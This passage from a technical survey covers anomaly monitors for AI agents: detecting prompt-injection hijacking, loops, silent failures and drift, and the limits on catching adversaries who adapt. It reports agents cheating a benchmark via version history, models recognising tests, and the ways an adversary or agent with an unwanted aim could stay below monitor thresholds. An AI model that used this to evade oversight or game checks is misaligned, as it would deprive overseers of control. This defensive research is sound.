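The content results may also be too high, because all the attacked sessions came from one language model, GLM-4-Flash, while eight models produced the benign ones. The detector may partly have learned to recognize GLM-4-Flash's writing. Zavrak found that the metadata did not identify the model but could not rule out that the content did. Timing would probably also help identify the model, since language models generate text at different speeds, so an event model fitted to these data could mistake signs of GLM-4-Flash for signs of an attack.

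On a second dataset, ATBench, the best AUROC from content was only 0.78. Its sessions have a median of two or three calls, which gives any detector little data.

### Hijacked agents and unfamiliar tools

Detection from metadata worked much better in Abbasi and colleagues' experiments. They studied indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. Their main dataset, AgentDrift, contains 12,536 synthetic sessions. A recurrent network given only the sequence of tool names and ten simple features, such as session length and the length of tool responses, reached an AUROC of 0.94. Its AUROC was about 0.02 lower on unseen tasks, a difference within the margin of error.

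Two differences may explain the contrast with Zavrak's result. A hijacked agent pursues the attacker's goal, so it is more likely to make different calls. Tasks within each AgentDrift domain, such as banking or email, also share one set of tools, so an unseen task introduces no unfamiliar tool names.

However, part of the signal came from how the data were generated. Even the harmless steps in attacked sessions had short responses, which suggests that the language model that wrote these sessions tended to keep their responses short. When Abbasi and colleagues removed the two response-length features from a detector that used only the simple features, its AUROC on new domains fell by 0.11 to 0.22.

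They then repeated the tests on AgentDojo, which contains recorded runs of real agents. The table shows the AUROC for detectors trained on each dataset.

| What the detector reads | AgentDrift | AgentDojo, trained on AgentDojo | AgentDojo, trained on AgentDrift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple features | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Tool sequence and simple features | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Embeddings of each step | 0.998 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
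| Word frequencies | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.52 |

Every detector did no better than guessing when it moved from AgentDrift to AgentDojo. This included the detectors that read the text, because they had mostly learned features of the dataset they were trained on. Within AgentDojo, searching for five fixed attack phrases gave an AUROC of 0.998, but real attackers would not limit themselves to these phrases.

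AlignmentCheck, a monitor that needs no training on either dataset, did much better, with an AUROC of 0.93 on AgentDojo. It gives a language model the user's request and the agent's actions, and prompts it to judge whether the latest action serves a goal the user did not set. It is also content-based, but it compares the content with the request instead of with examples of attacks.

Most of these detectors would still raise mainly false alarms if attacks were rare. If 2% of sessions were attacks, the recurrent network would have 24% precision and 68% recall on AgentDrift. On AgentDojo, AlignmentCheck would have 10% precision with a Llama model and 32% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Precision also depends on the mix of harmless sessions. For a simpler detector, it ranged from 12% when they were all ordinary to 4% when they were all designed to be hard to distinguish from attacks. In the eleven evaluations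 that Abbasi and colleagues audited, 16–86% of test samples were attacks or anomalies, and none of the evaluations varied this share.

Unfamiliar tools caused another failure. When Abbasi and colleagues replaced every tool name in the test data with "unknown", the recurrent network's AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.67 and its false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 74%. The training data contained no unknown tools, so the network had not learned how to treat them. When a random 20% of tool names were replaced with "unknown" during training, the AUROC was 0.79 and the false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7%. A neural point process also learns a list of numbers for each mark, so it could fail in the same way and could use the same remedy.

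### Tools in the wrong order

Some attacks change the order of an agent's calls, which metadata can show. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that learns the normal order from gateway logs. It first sorts tools into levels by which ones normally come before others. In a medical triage agent, for example, tools that analyze symptoms come before tools for individual departments. The detector then splits each session into short chains that follow these levels, and a language model summarizes the conditions under which each chain is normal. For instance, a chain that leads to orthopedics is normal for knee or arm pain. The detector flags a new session if it contains an unfamiliar chain or its content breaks these conditions.

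They tested it on the triage agent and an agent for company purchases, each with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal sessions. Half of the abnormal sessions had calls in a new order, and the other half had calls in a familiar order but with inconsistent content. Here are the results for the triage agent with the language model DeepSeek-V3.

| Method | New order caught | Inconsistent content caught | F1 |
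|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 120 of 150 | 113 of 150 | 0.85 |
| TraceAegis | 141 of 150 | 148 of 150 | 0.965 |

The published precision and recall imply a false-positive rate of about 3%. Both agents follow fixed workflows, so an unusual order is easy to define. A coding agent has many legitimate ways to fix the same fault, so a chain that hasn't been seen before would often be harmless.

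In a test of the detector TraceAegis at a technology company, a red team (staff who play the attackers) targeted an agent that searches code for vulnerabilities. One attack used a hidden payload in a configuration file to make the agent write its report before running the verification step. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 sessions with an abnormal sequence, a recall of 94%. Recall doesn't measure how many of the agent's normal runs the detector would have flagged.

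A marked Hawkes process could only approximate the rule that verification comes before the report, whereas a neural point process could learn it more exactly.

A detector trained mostly on attacks can flag any sequence as suspicious. *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (Del Rosario, 2026) describes a language model with eight billion parameters that was fine-tuned on about 81,000 examples, an estimated 90% of which concerned attacks. The model then classified 30 traces in the OpenTelemetry format as benign, suspicious or malicious.

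| | Called malicious | Called suspicious | Called benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 malicious traces | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| 15 benign traces | 10 | 5 | 0 |

The 66.7% false-positive rate that Zavrak cites comes from the ten benign traces that the model labeled malicious. With so few traces, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 40% and 90%. The model labeled no traces benign, so it did not distinguish attacks from normal work at all. In one false alarm, it labeled an agent's work as data theft when the agent had queried a database, made a PDF and emailed the report. The model was a poor detector even though it had answered 74% of the questions correctly on a multiple-choice security test.

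Del Rosario's training traces contain timestamps, but they came from templates and another language model. An event model fitted to them would learn invented gaps between events, as it would from the CERT data.

### Loops and silent failures

Agents also fail without an attacker. In a silent failure, the agent does not finish its task properly, but the software reports no error. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) studied such failures in two multi-agent systems, a stock market assistant and a research-writing assistant. It comes closest to testing timing on agent logs, because its 16 features include the running time of each step and of the whole session.

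A supervised ensemble of decision trees classified 98% of the stock assistant's runs correctly and 95% of the writing assistant's. A method that learned only from normal runs reached 96% and 90%. The most important features were counts, such as the number of steps and tools. Total duration was also among the ten most important features, but ranked lower.

This ranking is weak evidence about the value of timing. Pathak and colleagues labeled a run as anomalous if any agent or tool ran more than once, so the number of steps partly encodes the label. Of the 2,921 anomalous runs of the stock assistant, 1,484 contained such a repeat. The rule would also label the invented invoice repair as anomalous because it includes two test runs. Total and average times also discard the pattern of gaps that an event model uses. A long pause followed by a burst can have the same total time as a steady sequence.

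The anomalies that both methods missed mostly took a short but wrong path, without loops or errors. Their counts and durations looked normal.

When agents give up on a task, the number of steps can be a better sign of failure than the text. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) examined 660 runs of customer service agents for airlines and shops, of which only 64 succeeded. Most failures were omissions, in which the agent stopped early and often politely handed the customer to a person.

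| Signal | AUROC, all runs | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Text embedding | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Language model as judge | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| The agent model's internal activations | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Metadata outperformed content here, the reverse of Zavrak's result, though the embedding was slightly ahead in the shop runs. A successful conversation and an abandoned one can end with the same friendly message, so the text may contain little evidence of failure. The text signal also depended on which model played the simulated customer. When only that model was changed, from GPT-4o to an open model, the embedding's AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.55.

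An event model already has the number of steps in each run. But failed airline runs tended to be longer than successful ones, while failed shop runs were slightly shorter, so each kind of task needs its own baseline. The activations were the best signal, but only an operator with access to the model's internals can record them. At a false-positive rate of 10%, even a monitor that used them would have a precision of just 25% if one run in twenty failed, and 6% if one in a hundred did.

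Event models should be well suited to detecting loops, but harmless work also repeats. According to *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026), tool names alone cannot distinguish reasonable repetition from an unproductive loop. An agent that edits and tests ten times may be making progress each time. *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications* (2025) likewise found that analyzing only the structure of the calls misses some loops, so its method also checks whether the repeated steps have similar content.

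A hash of the arguments would help a monitor detect the simplest loops. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* intervenes after three consecutive calls with the same tool and arguments, and a monitor could apply this rule to hashes without reading any text. The rule would miss a loop in which the agent reworded the same search each time.

A language model can learn to find such errors from examples. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took about 32,000 good agent runs and used a language model to make a faulty copy of each. The faults were wrong actions, needless loops or detours, and work that continued after the task was finished or had become impossible. They then fine-tuned a small language model to find the faults, which raised its F1 score from 70% to 82%. The fine-tuned model correctly identified and described the faulty step in 54% of cases, up from 6%. On a type of task left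 out of training, its F1 score was 83%, about the same as when that type was included, but it located the fault in only 38% of cases. The detector uses the text of the agent's reasoning, actions and results, but not their timing.

Some runs go wrong gradually. The detector in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) scores each step by how far it departs from successful runs. In one failed run, its scores rose steadily as the agent followed a poor plan from step 5 to step 15. In another, it flagged step 6 but missed the original mistake at step 5, which scored just below the threshold. Adding up evidence across steps, as a CUSUM rule does, could help in such cases.

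### Misbehavior visible in the request rate

Speed was itself a warning sign in an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the best-known incident of this kind. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code to attack about thirty organizations. At the peak, the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second, a rate human hackers could not have matched.

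Such a rate shows that a machine is doing the work, but not that the work is malicious. At the typical speed that Zhu and colleagues measured, one coding agent makes at most about one call every five seconds, so three calls per second would take around 15 agents working at once. That many would stand out in the log of a single developer who normally runs one agent, but not in the pooled traffic of a large company. For a monitor at the attacked organization, the contrast with normal activity is clearer if the stolen account belongs to a person. Almost any event model would flag an account that normally opens a few files an hour and suddenly makes several requests per second.

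Other fast incidents may not be visible in the rate of tool calls. If the Claude Code agent that deleted 48,000 files did so with a single shell command, its action log would contain one event, while the operating system's log would contain thousands. To detect such an incident from its event rate, a monitor has to record events at the level where the damage occurs, in this case individual file deletions.

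These incidents show that timing can carry a signal, but not how well a detector would work. Measuring that would also require the rates of many harmless agents under similar conditions.

### Content as a mark

An event model can use content if the log stores some of it in the mark. Let $m$ be the type of action and $c$ a description of its content. The intensity of an event with both is

$$\lambda(t, m, c) = \lambda_m(t)\; p(c \mid m, t, H_t)$$

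The first factor is the usual intensity for that type of action. The second is the probability of the action's content, given the type, the time and the history. Unusual timing or content lowers the intensity, so an action can stand out because of either or the combination.

The simplest description is a label. In the earlier example of single-event scores, abnormal emails occurred at a rate of 0.001 per minute. Suppose the log also records whether the agent has written to the address before, and that all abnormal emails but only 2% of normal ones go to new addresses. When the intensity of normal emails is 0.1 per minute, the intensity of those to new addresses is 0.002 per minute. The table shows the probability that an email is abnormal.

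| Normal email intensity at that moment | Without the label | Email to a new address |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per minute | 1% | 33% |
| 0.0001 per minute | 91% | 99.8% |

With this label, the last event of the invoice repair would look different if the email went to a thief. A program at the gateway can compare the recipient's address with earlier ones and store only "new" or "known", so the monitor's operators never have to read the message. The label fails if the attacker uses a known address.

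A label can also express risk. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a probe that estimates the risk tier of an agent's next tool call before the call runs. The probe is a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. Where the activations are not available, a language model could read the call and assign a similar label. The event model could then learn how often high-risk calls normally occur and what usually precedes them, which could help it flag five such calls within a minute even though a single one may be routine.

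Any mistakes the classifier makes carry over into the labels. *Hodoscope* (2026) describes agents that cheated on a programming benchmark by looking up the correct solution in the project's version history. When asked about such an action, Claude Opus 4.6 called it "a routine investigation step" and recognized the problem only after being told about this kind of cheating. The paper's method looks for unusual patterns across many agents' actions without a list of known misbehavior, and it found a similar exploit in another benchmark.

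Embeddings keep more of the content than a label does, but they are harder to model. With 384 numbers per text, the content term can dominate the log-likelihood, so that an unusual time gap hardly affects the score. High-dimensional likelihoods can also rank abnormal cases as normal, as they have with images. An analyst can avoid this by grouping similar embeddings and using the group as the mark, as Göbbels did with outage messages at ING. Alternatively, the analyst can measure how far a call is from the most similar earlier call of the same type, and calibrate this distance on held-out sessions. Neither method is likely to detect one changed account number, since Zavrak's embeddings did poorly at revealing attacks that changed only arguments. For recipients, file paths and amounts, an exact comparison with earlier values is more useful.

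An operator could also keep content outside the event model and use a language model's assessment of it to adjust an existing monitor's scores, as in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection of Information Operations Users via Behavioral and Language Patterns*. This avoids refitting the event model, but the model then cannot learn how content affects what happens next, for example that reading a file of credentials makes a login to another system more likely.

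## Keeping the baseline current when normal behavior changes

A monitor's thresholds are valid only while new sessions resemble the normal sessions used to set them. A change in normal behavior, called drift, can make the thresholds invalid, and an AI agent's behavior can drift much faster than a person's.

### What changes an agent's normal behavior

| Change | Typical speed | Effect on the log |
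|---|---|---|
| Load on the model's servers | Minutes | Longer or shorter gaps |
| New model, prompt or default setting | Overnight | Different gaps and a different mix of calls |
| New or altered tools | Overnight | New marks and running times |
| Looser approval rules | Overnight, or over months | Fewer waits for a person |
| Different tasks | Weeks to months | Longer runs, other tools |

Overnight changes are frequent. Anthropic's changelog for Claude Code lists seven releases in the twelve days from October 30 to November 10, 2026. One made Claude Fable 5.2 the default Fable model, and others altered the approval rules. Since November 4, background sub-agents on all providers move a shell command to the background after three minutes, which shortens some of the longest gaps in a log. Since November 3, rereading an unchanged file returns the whole file instead of a short notice, which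 changes the response lengths that some detectors use.

An agent's behavior can also change while its model stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints in spring 2026 to three changes in the software around the model. The first lowered the default reasoning effort. The second was a bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for over an hour. The third was an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls. Each affected different users on a different schedule, so Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in feedback.

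According to the news site Claw Times, Stella Laurenzo, director of AMD's AI group, analyzed 234,760 tool calls and found that the average number of code reads before an edit had fallen from 6.6 to 2. An event model might have detected this drop earlier, since the type and order of calls are enough to detect it.

Users change their habits more gradually. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then declined somewhat. A monitor that flags unusually long runs would therefore have needed a new threshold. Approval waits also become less common in the logs as users gain experience, since new users let the agent act without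 any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Users are also requesting larger tasks. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the share of individual Codex users who requested at least one task worth more than eight hours of skilled human work rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Total volume can grow even faster. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson measured OpenAI researchers' usage by its value at public prices. If the number of calls grew at that rate, a baseline refitted once a month would be about half the actual rate just before each refit.

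One user can cause a similar jump from one run to the next. In *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, Blahunka (2026) timed a 14.6-hour run and found that the model was working only 26% of the time. After a few workflow changes, the agents built twice as many features in the next run. The software an agent works on changes too. The company in *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) deployed new versions of its system 232 times in 126 days.

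People's behavior is more stable than agents'. In the Los Alamos and Imperial College data, models fitted to a few weeks of human activity mostly still fit the following weeks. People also tend to change individually, such as when they change jobs or buy a house, whereas one software release can change every agent in a company at once.

### Ordinary variation and drift

An agent can act differently each time it receives the same request, so a new sequence of calls does not prove that its normal behavior has changed. Fournier, Limonad and David, in *Agentic AI Process Observability*, measured this variation by running a small calculator application 290 times on the formula 1 + 2 − 3 × 4/5. In the application, a manager agent delegated work to one agent that broke down the formula and another that calculated with tools. The researchers then used process discovery, which reconstructs a flowchart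 of a process from its event logs.

The flowchart showed several unplanned paths. The language model sometimes added parentheses to the formula, which has none, so the calculator agent called the tool for parentheses. In most runs, the manager called the arithmetic tools directly, although its instructions prohibited this. Fournier and colleagues distinguish decision points, where the agents' instructions specify a branch, from variation points, where the branch arises by accident.

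All this variation came from one unchanged system, so none of it was drift. Drift would be a change in how often the agents take each path. If 10% of the 290 runs take a certain path, then without drift about 10 of 100 runs after an update should take it, with a standard deviation of about 3.5, including the uncertainty in the original share. A count of 13 would be unremarkable, but 21 would be good evidence of drift.

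Rare paths need more data. To have a 95% chance of seeing a path with probability $p$ at least once, the analyst needs enough runs $n$ that

$$(1-p)^n < 0.05$$

For a 95% chance of including a path that the agents take 1% of the time, a baseline needs 299 runs, slightly more than Fournier and colleagues had. If a path first appears after an update, the baseline may therefore just have been too small to include it. Real logs vary more than these runs did, because users' requests differ.

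Normal behavior may also be unacceptable. The manager's direct calls breached its instructions, and a baseline fitted to these runs would count them as normal from the start.

### Refitting and forgetting

The simplest way to keep a baseline current is to refit it on a schedule. In *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends collecting data for two to four weeks and then updating the baseline on a rolling window that is weekly for agents under active development and monthly or longer for stable ones. AWS warns that a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day as anomalous.

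A rolling window adapts slowly. One week after an update, three quarters of the data in a 28-day window still reflects the old behavior. Claude Code is updated so often that such a window would also mix many versions, and a model fitted to it might not describe any of them well.

Exponential forgetting replaces the window's sharp edge with gradually falling weights. With a half-life of $h$ days, a session that is $a$ days old gets the weight

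$$w = 2^{-a/h}$$

If session weights have a half-life of seven days, sessions from a week ago count half as much as today's, and those from four weeks ago count one sixteenth as much. If an update raises an agent's rate from 30 to 60 calls an hour, the baseline rises to 45 after one week and 52.5 after two.

Faster forgetting makes the estimates less precise. For an agent with steady activity, a seven-day half-life gives about the same precision as a plain average over the last 20 days, and a one-day half-life about the same as one over the last three. The problem is worst for rare but regular work. An agent that closes the accounts once a month will look unusual every time, because the previous occasion has almost no weight left in the baseline.

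### A separate baseline for each version

An operator who knows when an agent changed can start a new baseline at that moment. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a strict version of this approach for a monitor that compares an agent's reasoning with a stored record of normal reasoning. When the provider releases a new model version, the operator suspends the agent, discards the old record, and builds and validates a new one before reinstating the agent.

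This rule avoids judging new behavior by an old standard, but it is hard to apply to every release. Seven releases in twelve days leave less than two days of data for each, while AWS recommends at least two weeks. A practical compromise is to start a new baseline only when the model, the tool list, the system prompt or an important setting changes. Its parameters can start at the old baseline's values and be updated as new sessions arrive.

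A provider can also update a model without changing its version label, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes a possible case, in which GPT-4o served as an evaluator of self-adapting agents. The measured effect ranged from 0.74 to 1.74 in eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight in June, under the same dated model name. The paper concludes that the provider must have silently updated the model. The zeros could also come from a fault in the test software, though the researchers checked that the protocol and model name were the same.

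*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a suspected silent change, but on weaker evidence. Claude Sonnet 4's code for a database function passed every test one day and failed one the next. The model can write different code each time, so a single failure may be due to chance.

An outdated baseline can cause false alarms that the AUROC doesn't reflect, because the AUROC depends only on how sessions rank against each other. If an update raises every session's score by the same amount, the AUROC stays the same, but the old threshold may flag most normal sessions. Something like this happened to Dubey's monitor, which flagged 75% of healthy runs after a switch to another model.

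### Replaying fixed tasks after an update

Instead of waiting for new sessions, an operator can run the updated agent on a fixed set of tasks and compare the results with earlier ones. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends doing this automatically whenever the model, the prompts or the underlying documents change. *RADE* (2026) measures the difference between versions $t$ and $t+1$ as

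$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr\big[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\big]$$

where $g_t(x)$ is the kind of outcome that version $t$ chooses for request $x$, such as answering, refusing or authorizing an action. The measure misses changes in content when the kind of outcome stays the same.

A nonzero value can also be ordinary variation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* summarizes work by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who found that the same model version gave a different answer 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when asked again. At 7%, an unchanged model would differ on about 14 of 200 tasks, with a standard deviation of 3.6, so 16 differences after an update would be little evidence that its behavior had changed. Agents probably vary more because each run involves many decisions, so the operator should first run the old version twice to measure how often its results differ.

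The sequence of calls is more useful to an event model than the outcome. *AgentAssay* (2026) condenses each run into 14 numbers that describe its structure and how often it used each tool, and compares these numbers between versions. *Chronicle* (2026) reruns a recorded session with one component changed and takes the remaining responses from the record. This helps find the cause of a difference, but recorded responses arrive without the original delays, so the operator has to run the real model and tools to learn the new gaps between events.

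Fixed tasks can also miss what happens in daily use. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regression before Anthropic added the 25-word instruction, but a broader set of tests later found a 3% drop. The bug that deleted earlier reasoning appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which a quick test would never produce.

### Peers and fleet-wide changes

A monitor can also compare an agent with others that have the same role and software. If an update doubles every coding agent's action rate, the agents will still match one another, and any agent that stays at the old rate, perhaps because it missed the update, will stand out. Peer comparison adapts immediately and needs no record of versions. It fails when agents with the same role do different work. Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10% of Codex users run three or more agents at once at some point each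 week, and their logs will differ from those of users who run one. Peer comparison also cannot detect misconduct that affects all the agents equally.

A change that affects many agents together therefore needs its own test. In *Changepoint detection on a graph of time series*, Hallgren, Heard and Turcotte (2021) developed one for employees' accounts, using 58 days of Los Alamos login records that included red-team attacks. For each user, they counted the logins from each computer in each hour and looked for changepoints, moments when the distribution of logins across computers changed. They linked two users if both logged in from the same computer on the same day.

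Treating each user separately worked poorly because a strict setting missed faint signs of the attack, while a lenient one raised many false alarms over harmless changes. Hallgren and colleagues instead assumed that linked users are more likely to change at about the same time, since intruders often have to take over several accounts to move through a network. Their model requires strong evidence for a change in one user, but less for a change shared by several linked users. It detected weak signs of the red team while limiting false alarms.

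Agents may change behavior together for a harmless reason. If all agents on one software version change within an hour, the likely cause is an update. If the agents that change run different versions but exchange messages or files, an attack may be spreading among them. The monitor therefore needs data on which agents share software and which ones communicate. The method of Hallgren and colleagues would need adapting for live use, because it analyzes a completed record with a slow sampling algorithm.

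Counting flagged agents can help in the meantime. If a monitor flags 1% of normal agents a day, a company with 200 agents should expect about two flags. If it flags eighty in one afternoon, reviewers should look for a common cause instead of investigating each agent separately. AWS recommends showing anomalies and deployments on the same dashboard, which lets reviewers check whether an update explains the anomalies. A fleet-wide change without a known deployment deserves more attention, since it could be an unannounced update by the provider or a compromised component. If a provider releases an update gradually, however, the agents will change on different days and the common cause will be harder to see.

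Change-point methods also need a stable signal. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) applied a CUSUM rule to the prediction error of world models, which are networks that predict how an agent's environment will respond. This error kept shifting by itself, so the rule had a false-positive rate above 95% even without drift. With language model agents, subtracting the peer average from an agent's signal before looking for changes would remove the fluctuations the agents share, such as those from server load.

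### Slow misconduct and the fixed reference

If the baseline adapts slowly, reviewers get many alarms after each update, but a baseline that adapts quickly also absorbs misconduct that increases slowly. The table shows this tradeoff for the CUSUM monitor from the earlier example, which looks for a tripling of the normal rate. The second column shows how long the sum keeps drifting toward an alarm if an update doubles the rate of an agent that works around the clock. The third shows how far an agent's rate ends up above the baseline if it gradually doubles every ten weeks.

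| Half-life of the baseline | Upward drift after an update | Excess during slow growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 4 hours | 1.4% |
| 7 days | 1 day | 10% |
| 70 days | 10 days | 100% |

At first, the sum reaches a threshold of 8 after about 80 minutes. With a 70-day half-life, each of a company's 200 agents could therefore raise false alarms for more than a week. With a one-day half-life, the false alarms soon stop, but the slow growth is almost undetectable.

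Leaving flagged sessions out of the baseline keeps out sudden misconduct, but it does not resolve the conflict, because slow misconduct never gets flagged and so enters the baseline. After an update, the rule can also exclude most new sessions, so that the baseline never comes to reflect the new behavior.

A better solution is to keep a fixed model alongside the adaptive one. Suppose an agent normally reads files containing credentials four times a day, this rate doubles every ten weeks, and the adaptive baseline has a half-life of seven days.

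| Week | Actual reads per day | Adaptive baseline | Fixed reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 8 | 7.3 | 4 |
| 20 | 16 | 14.5 | 4 |
| 30 | 32 | 29.1 | 4 |

Even in week 30, the adaptive baseline is only about 10% behind. A count of 32 reads is well within its normal daily variation but eight times what the fixed reference predicts. If both models flag an agent, its behavior probably changed recently. If only the fixed reference flags it, the change was either slow or old enough that the adaptive baseline has adjusted to it.

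Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, compared simulated agents against a fixed reference, which records an agent's mix of tools and depth of delegation when the operator first authorizes it. In one simulation of 300 steps, the share of two harmless reading tools fell from 72% to 26%, while the share of two riskier tools for writing and sending rose from 20% to 70%. The distance from the reference rose from 0.15 to 0.22, but a rule checker found no violations because every action was permitted. Fernandez also proves that a monitor checking only individual actions against rules cannot determine whether the overall pattern still matches the original.

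Across the experiments, detection took between 9 and 258 steps after the drift began. At the median of 25 calls per session in *TraceLab*, 258 steps would be about ten sessions. These results probably overstate how well the method works, because Fernandez scripted the drift and the agents had no updates or new tasks to cause harmless changes.

Normal behavior will also drift away from the fixed reference for legitimate reasons, as AWS warns, so the reference is better suited to periodic review than to immediate alarms. Each week, a reviewer could look at the largest differences between the two models and check whether a known update or a new assignment explains them. If so, the operator sets a new reference. If the operator resets the reference automatically, it becomes another adaptive baseline, and an attacker could gradually corrupt it too.

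### New agents

A new agent has no past behavior to compare with. To set a threshold that flags at most 1% of normal sessions, a monitor needs at least 99 held-out sessions, or 199 if it uses two-sided p-values. At ten sessions a day, collecting 99 takes about ten days, and the agent may change before then. If the agent misbehaves from its first day, its baseline will also include that misbehavior.

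The monitor can start with the baseline of similar agents and gradually give the new agent's own record more weight. Suppose the peers average 30 calls an hour, and the analyst treats this as equivalent to ten hours of observation. If the new agent makes 300 calls in its first five hours, the combined estimate is

$$\frac{10 \times 30 + 300}{10 + 5} = 40 \text{ calls per hour}$$

After 100 hours at the same pace, the estimate would be about 57, close to the agent's own rate of 60. The analyst should keep the comparison with peers as a separate check, because the combined estimate will eventually approach the agent's own rate, however unusual that rate is.

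Replaying tasks before the agent starts real work can supply more data, including its normal gaps between calls, but it can't show when future users will make requests or give approvals. Until the baseline includes enough real sessions, a person should review some of them, particularly those with rare or risky actions, to keep undetected misconduct out of the initial baseline.

### Testing in time order

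Researchers should test a monitor in chronological order, training the model on one period, setting the threshold on a later period and measuring performance on a period after that. If they instead assign sessions to training and testing at random, the model learns from software versions that did not exist at the time of many test sessions, and the test does not show how much performance drops after a software update.

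This effect could be large in the *TraceLab* data, which Zhu and colleagues collected from sessions with 23 models between September 2025 and June 2026. Claude Opus 4.7, which appeared on April 16, and its successor, Opus 4.8, account for 71% of the Claude data. A model trained only on earlier sessions would have to score all of this activity without training examples from either version, whereas a random split would put both versions in the training data.

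Researchers should also test the updating procedure. In the test, the monitor should score each session before learning from it, refit on the same schedule as in real use, and receive reviewers' labels only when they would have arrived in practice. An average false-positive rate over the whole test period can hide short bursts of false alarms. If a monitor flags 1% of normal sessions in each of nine weeks and 50% in the week after an update, the average over the ten equally busy weeks is about 6%.

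## Adversaries who adapt to the monitor

An adversary may choose actions that the monitor is unlikely to flag, whereas a software update changes an agent's behavior without regard to the monitor. Detection rates measured on past attacks can therefore overstate how well the monitor will detect future attacks. How much they overstate it depends on what causes the harmful actions.

### Errors, hijacking and unwanted aims

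| Case | Who might adapt to the monitor | What they would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| The agent errs | Nobody | Nothing |
| Planted instructions hijack the agent | The author of the instructions | What the log records, how this company's agents normally behave, and the threshold |
| The agent pursues an unwanted aim | The agent itself | What the log records and the threshold |

An agent that makes a mistake, such as repeating a failed call, does not try to hide it. Past failures therefore predict future ones reasonably well, as long as the baseline is current.

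A hijacked agent follows instructions that an outsider planted in something the agent reads. The outsider usually writes them in advance without seeing the company's logs, so they must guess what normal activity looks like. The hijacking starts at a particular event, so a monitor can compare the calls before and after that event, or the later calls with the user's request.

An agent with an unwanted aim of its own is the hardest case, because the monitor's picture of normal behavior comes from the agent's own actions, and the agent can reproduce that behavior without outside information. This baseline may include misconduct from the start, and comparing the agent with its peers is less effective if they are copies of the same model and share the aim. Tests can also mislead, since developers report in recent system cards (the safety reports published with new models) that some models show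 signs of recognizing when they are being tested.

### Why resemblance defeats an anomaly detector

Let $P$ be the probability distribution of the logs that normal sessions produce, and $Q$ the distribution for harmful ones. Every detector that reads only these logs obeys

$$\text{recall} - \text{false-positive rate} \le \mathrm{TV}(P, Q)$$

The total variation distance $\mathrm{TV}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ assign to the same set of logs. If harmful sessions produce the same distribution of logs as normal ones, the distance is zero, and the detector flags both equally often. At a distance of 0.05 and a false-positive rate of 1%, recall cannot exceed 6%.

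Logging more information, such as whether an email's recipient is new, can raise this limit, but using a better model cannot.

### What resemblance costs the opponent

An adversary who stays close to normal behavior to avoid detection can do only a limited amount. *Fundamental Limits of Covert Packet Insertion* (Soltani, Goeckel and colleagues, 2019) proves that if an observer of network traffic sees only the packets' times, the number of extra packets that can be hidden among $N$ normal ones grows only as $\sqrt{N}$. If the number grows faster, the observer detects them with near certainty. The result holds for Poisson processes and for other processes with independent gaps between packets.

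Suppose a company expects 10,000 calls from its agents in some period, with a standard deviation of 100. If an opponent adds 14 calls, even the best test of the total does little better than guessing. If the opponent adds 400, a threshold halfway between the two expected totals misses the addition about 2% of the time, with a similar false alarm rate. To hide twice as many calls, the opponent needs four times as much normal activity and so must wait four times as long.

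To avoid detection, the adversary also has to keep to common actions on systems the agents already use. Each type of action has its own normal count, so any extra instance of an action that agents almost never take would look abnormal.

These limits apply to the number of extra actions, not to the harm each one does. Replacing a normal email with a harmful one does not change the count.

### Limiting harm without catching everything

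A monitor can be useful even if it takes days to catch a patient adversary. *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2025) studies an adversary who knows a CUSUM monitor's false-alarm setting and uses it to choose how much to change the monitored signal. The paper models this signal as Brownian motion, a continuous random path that approximates an accumulating count, and defines damage as the size of the change times the detection delay.

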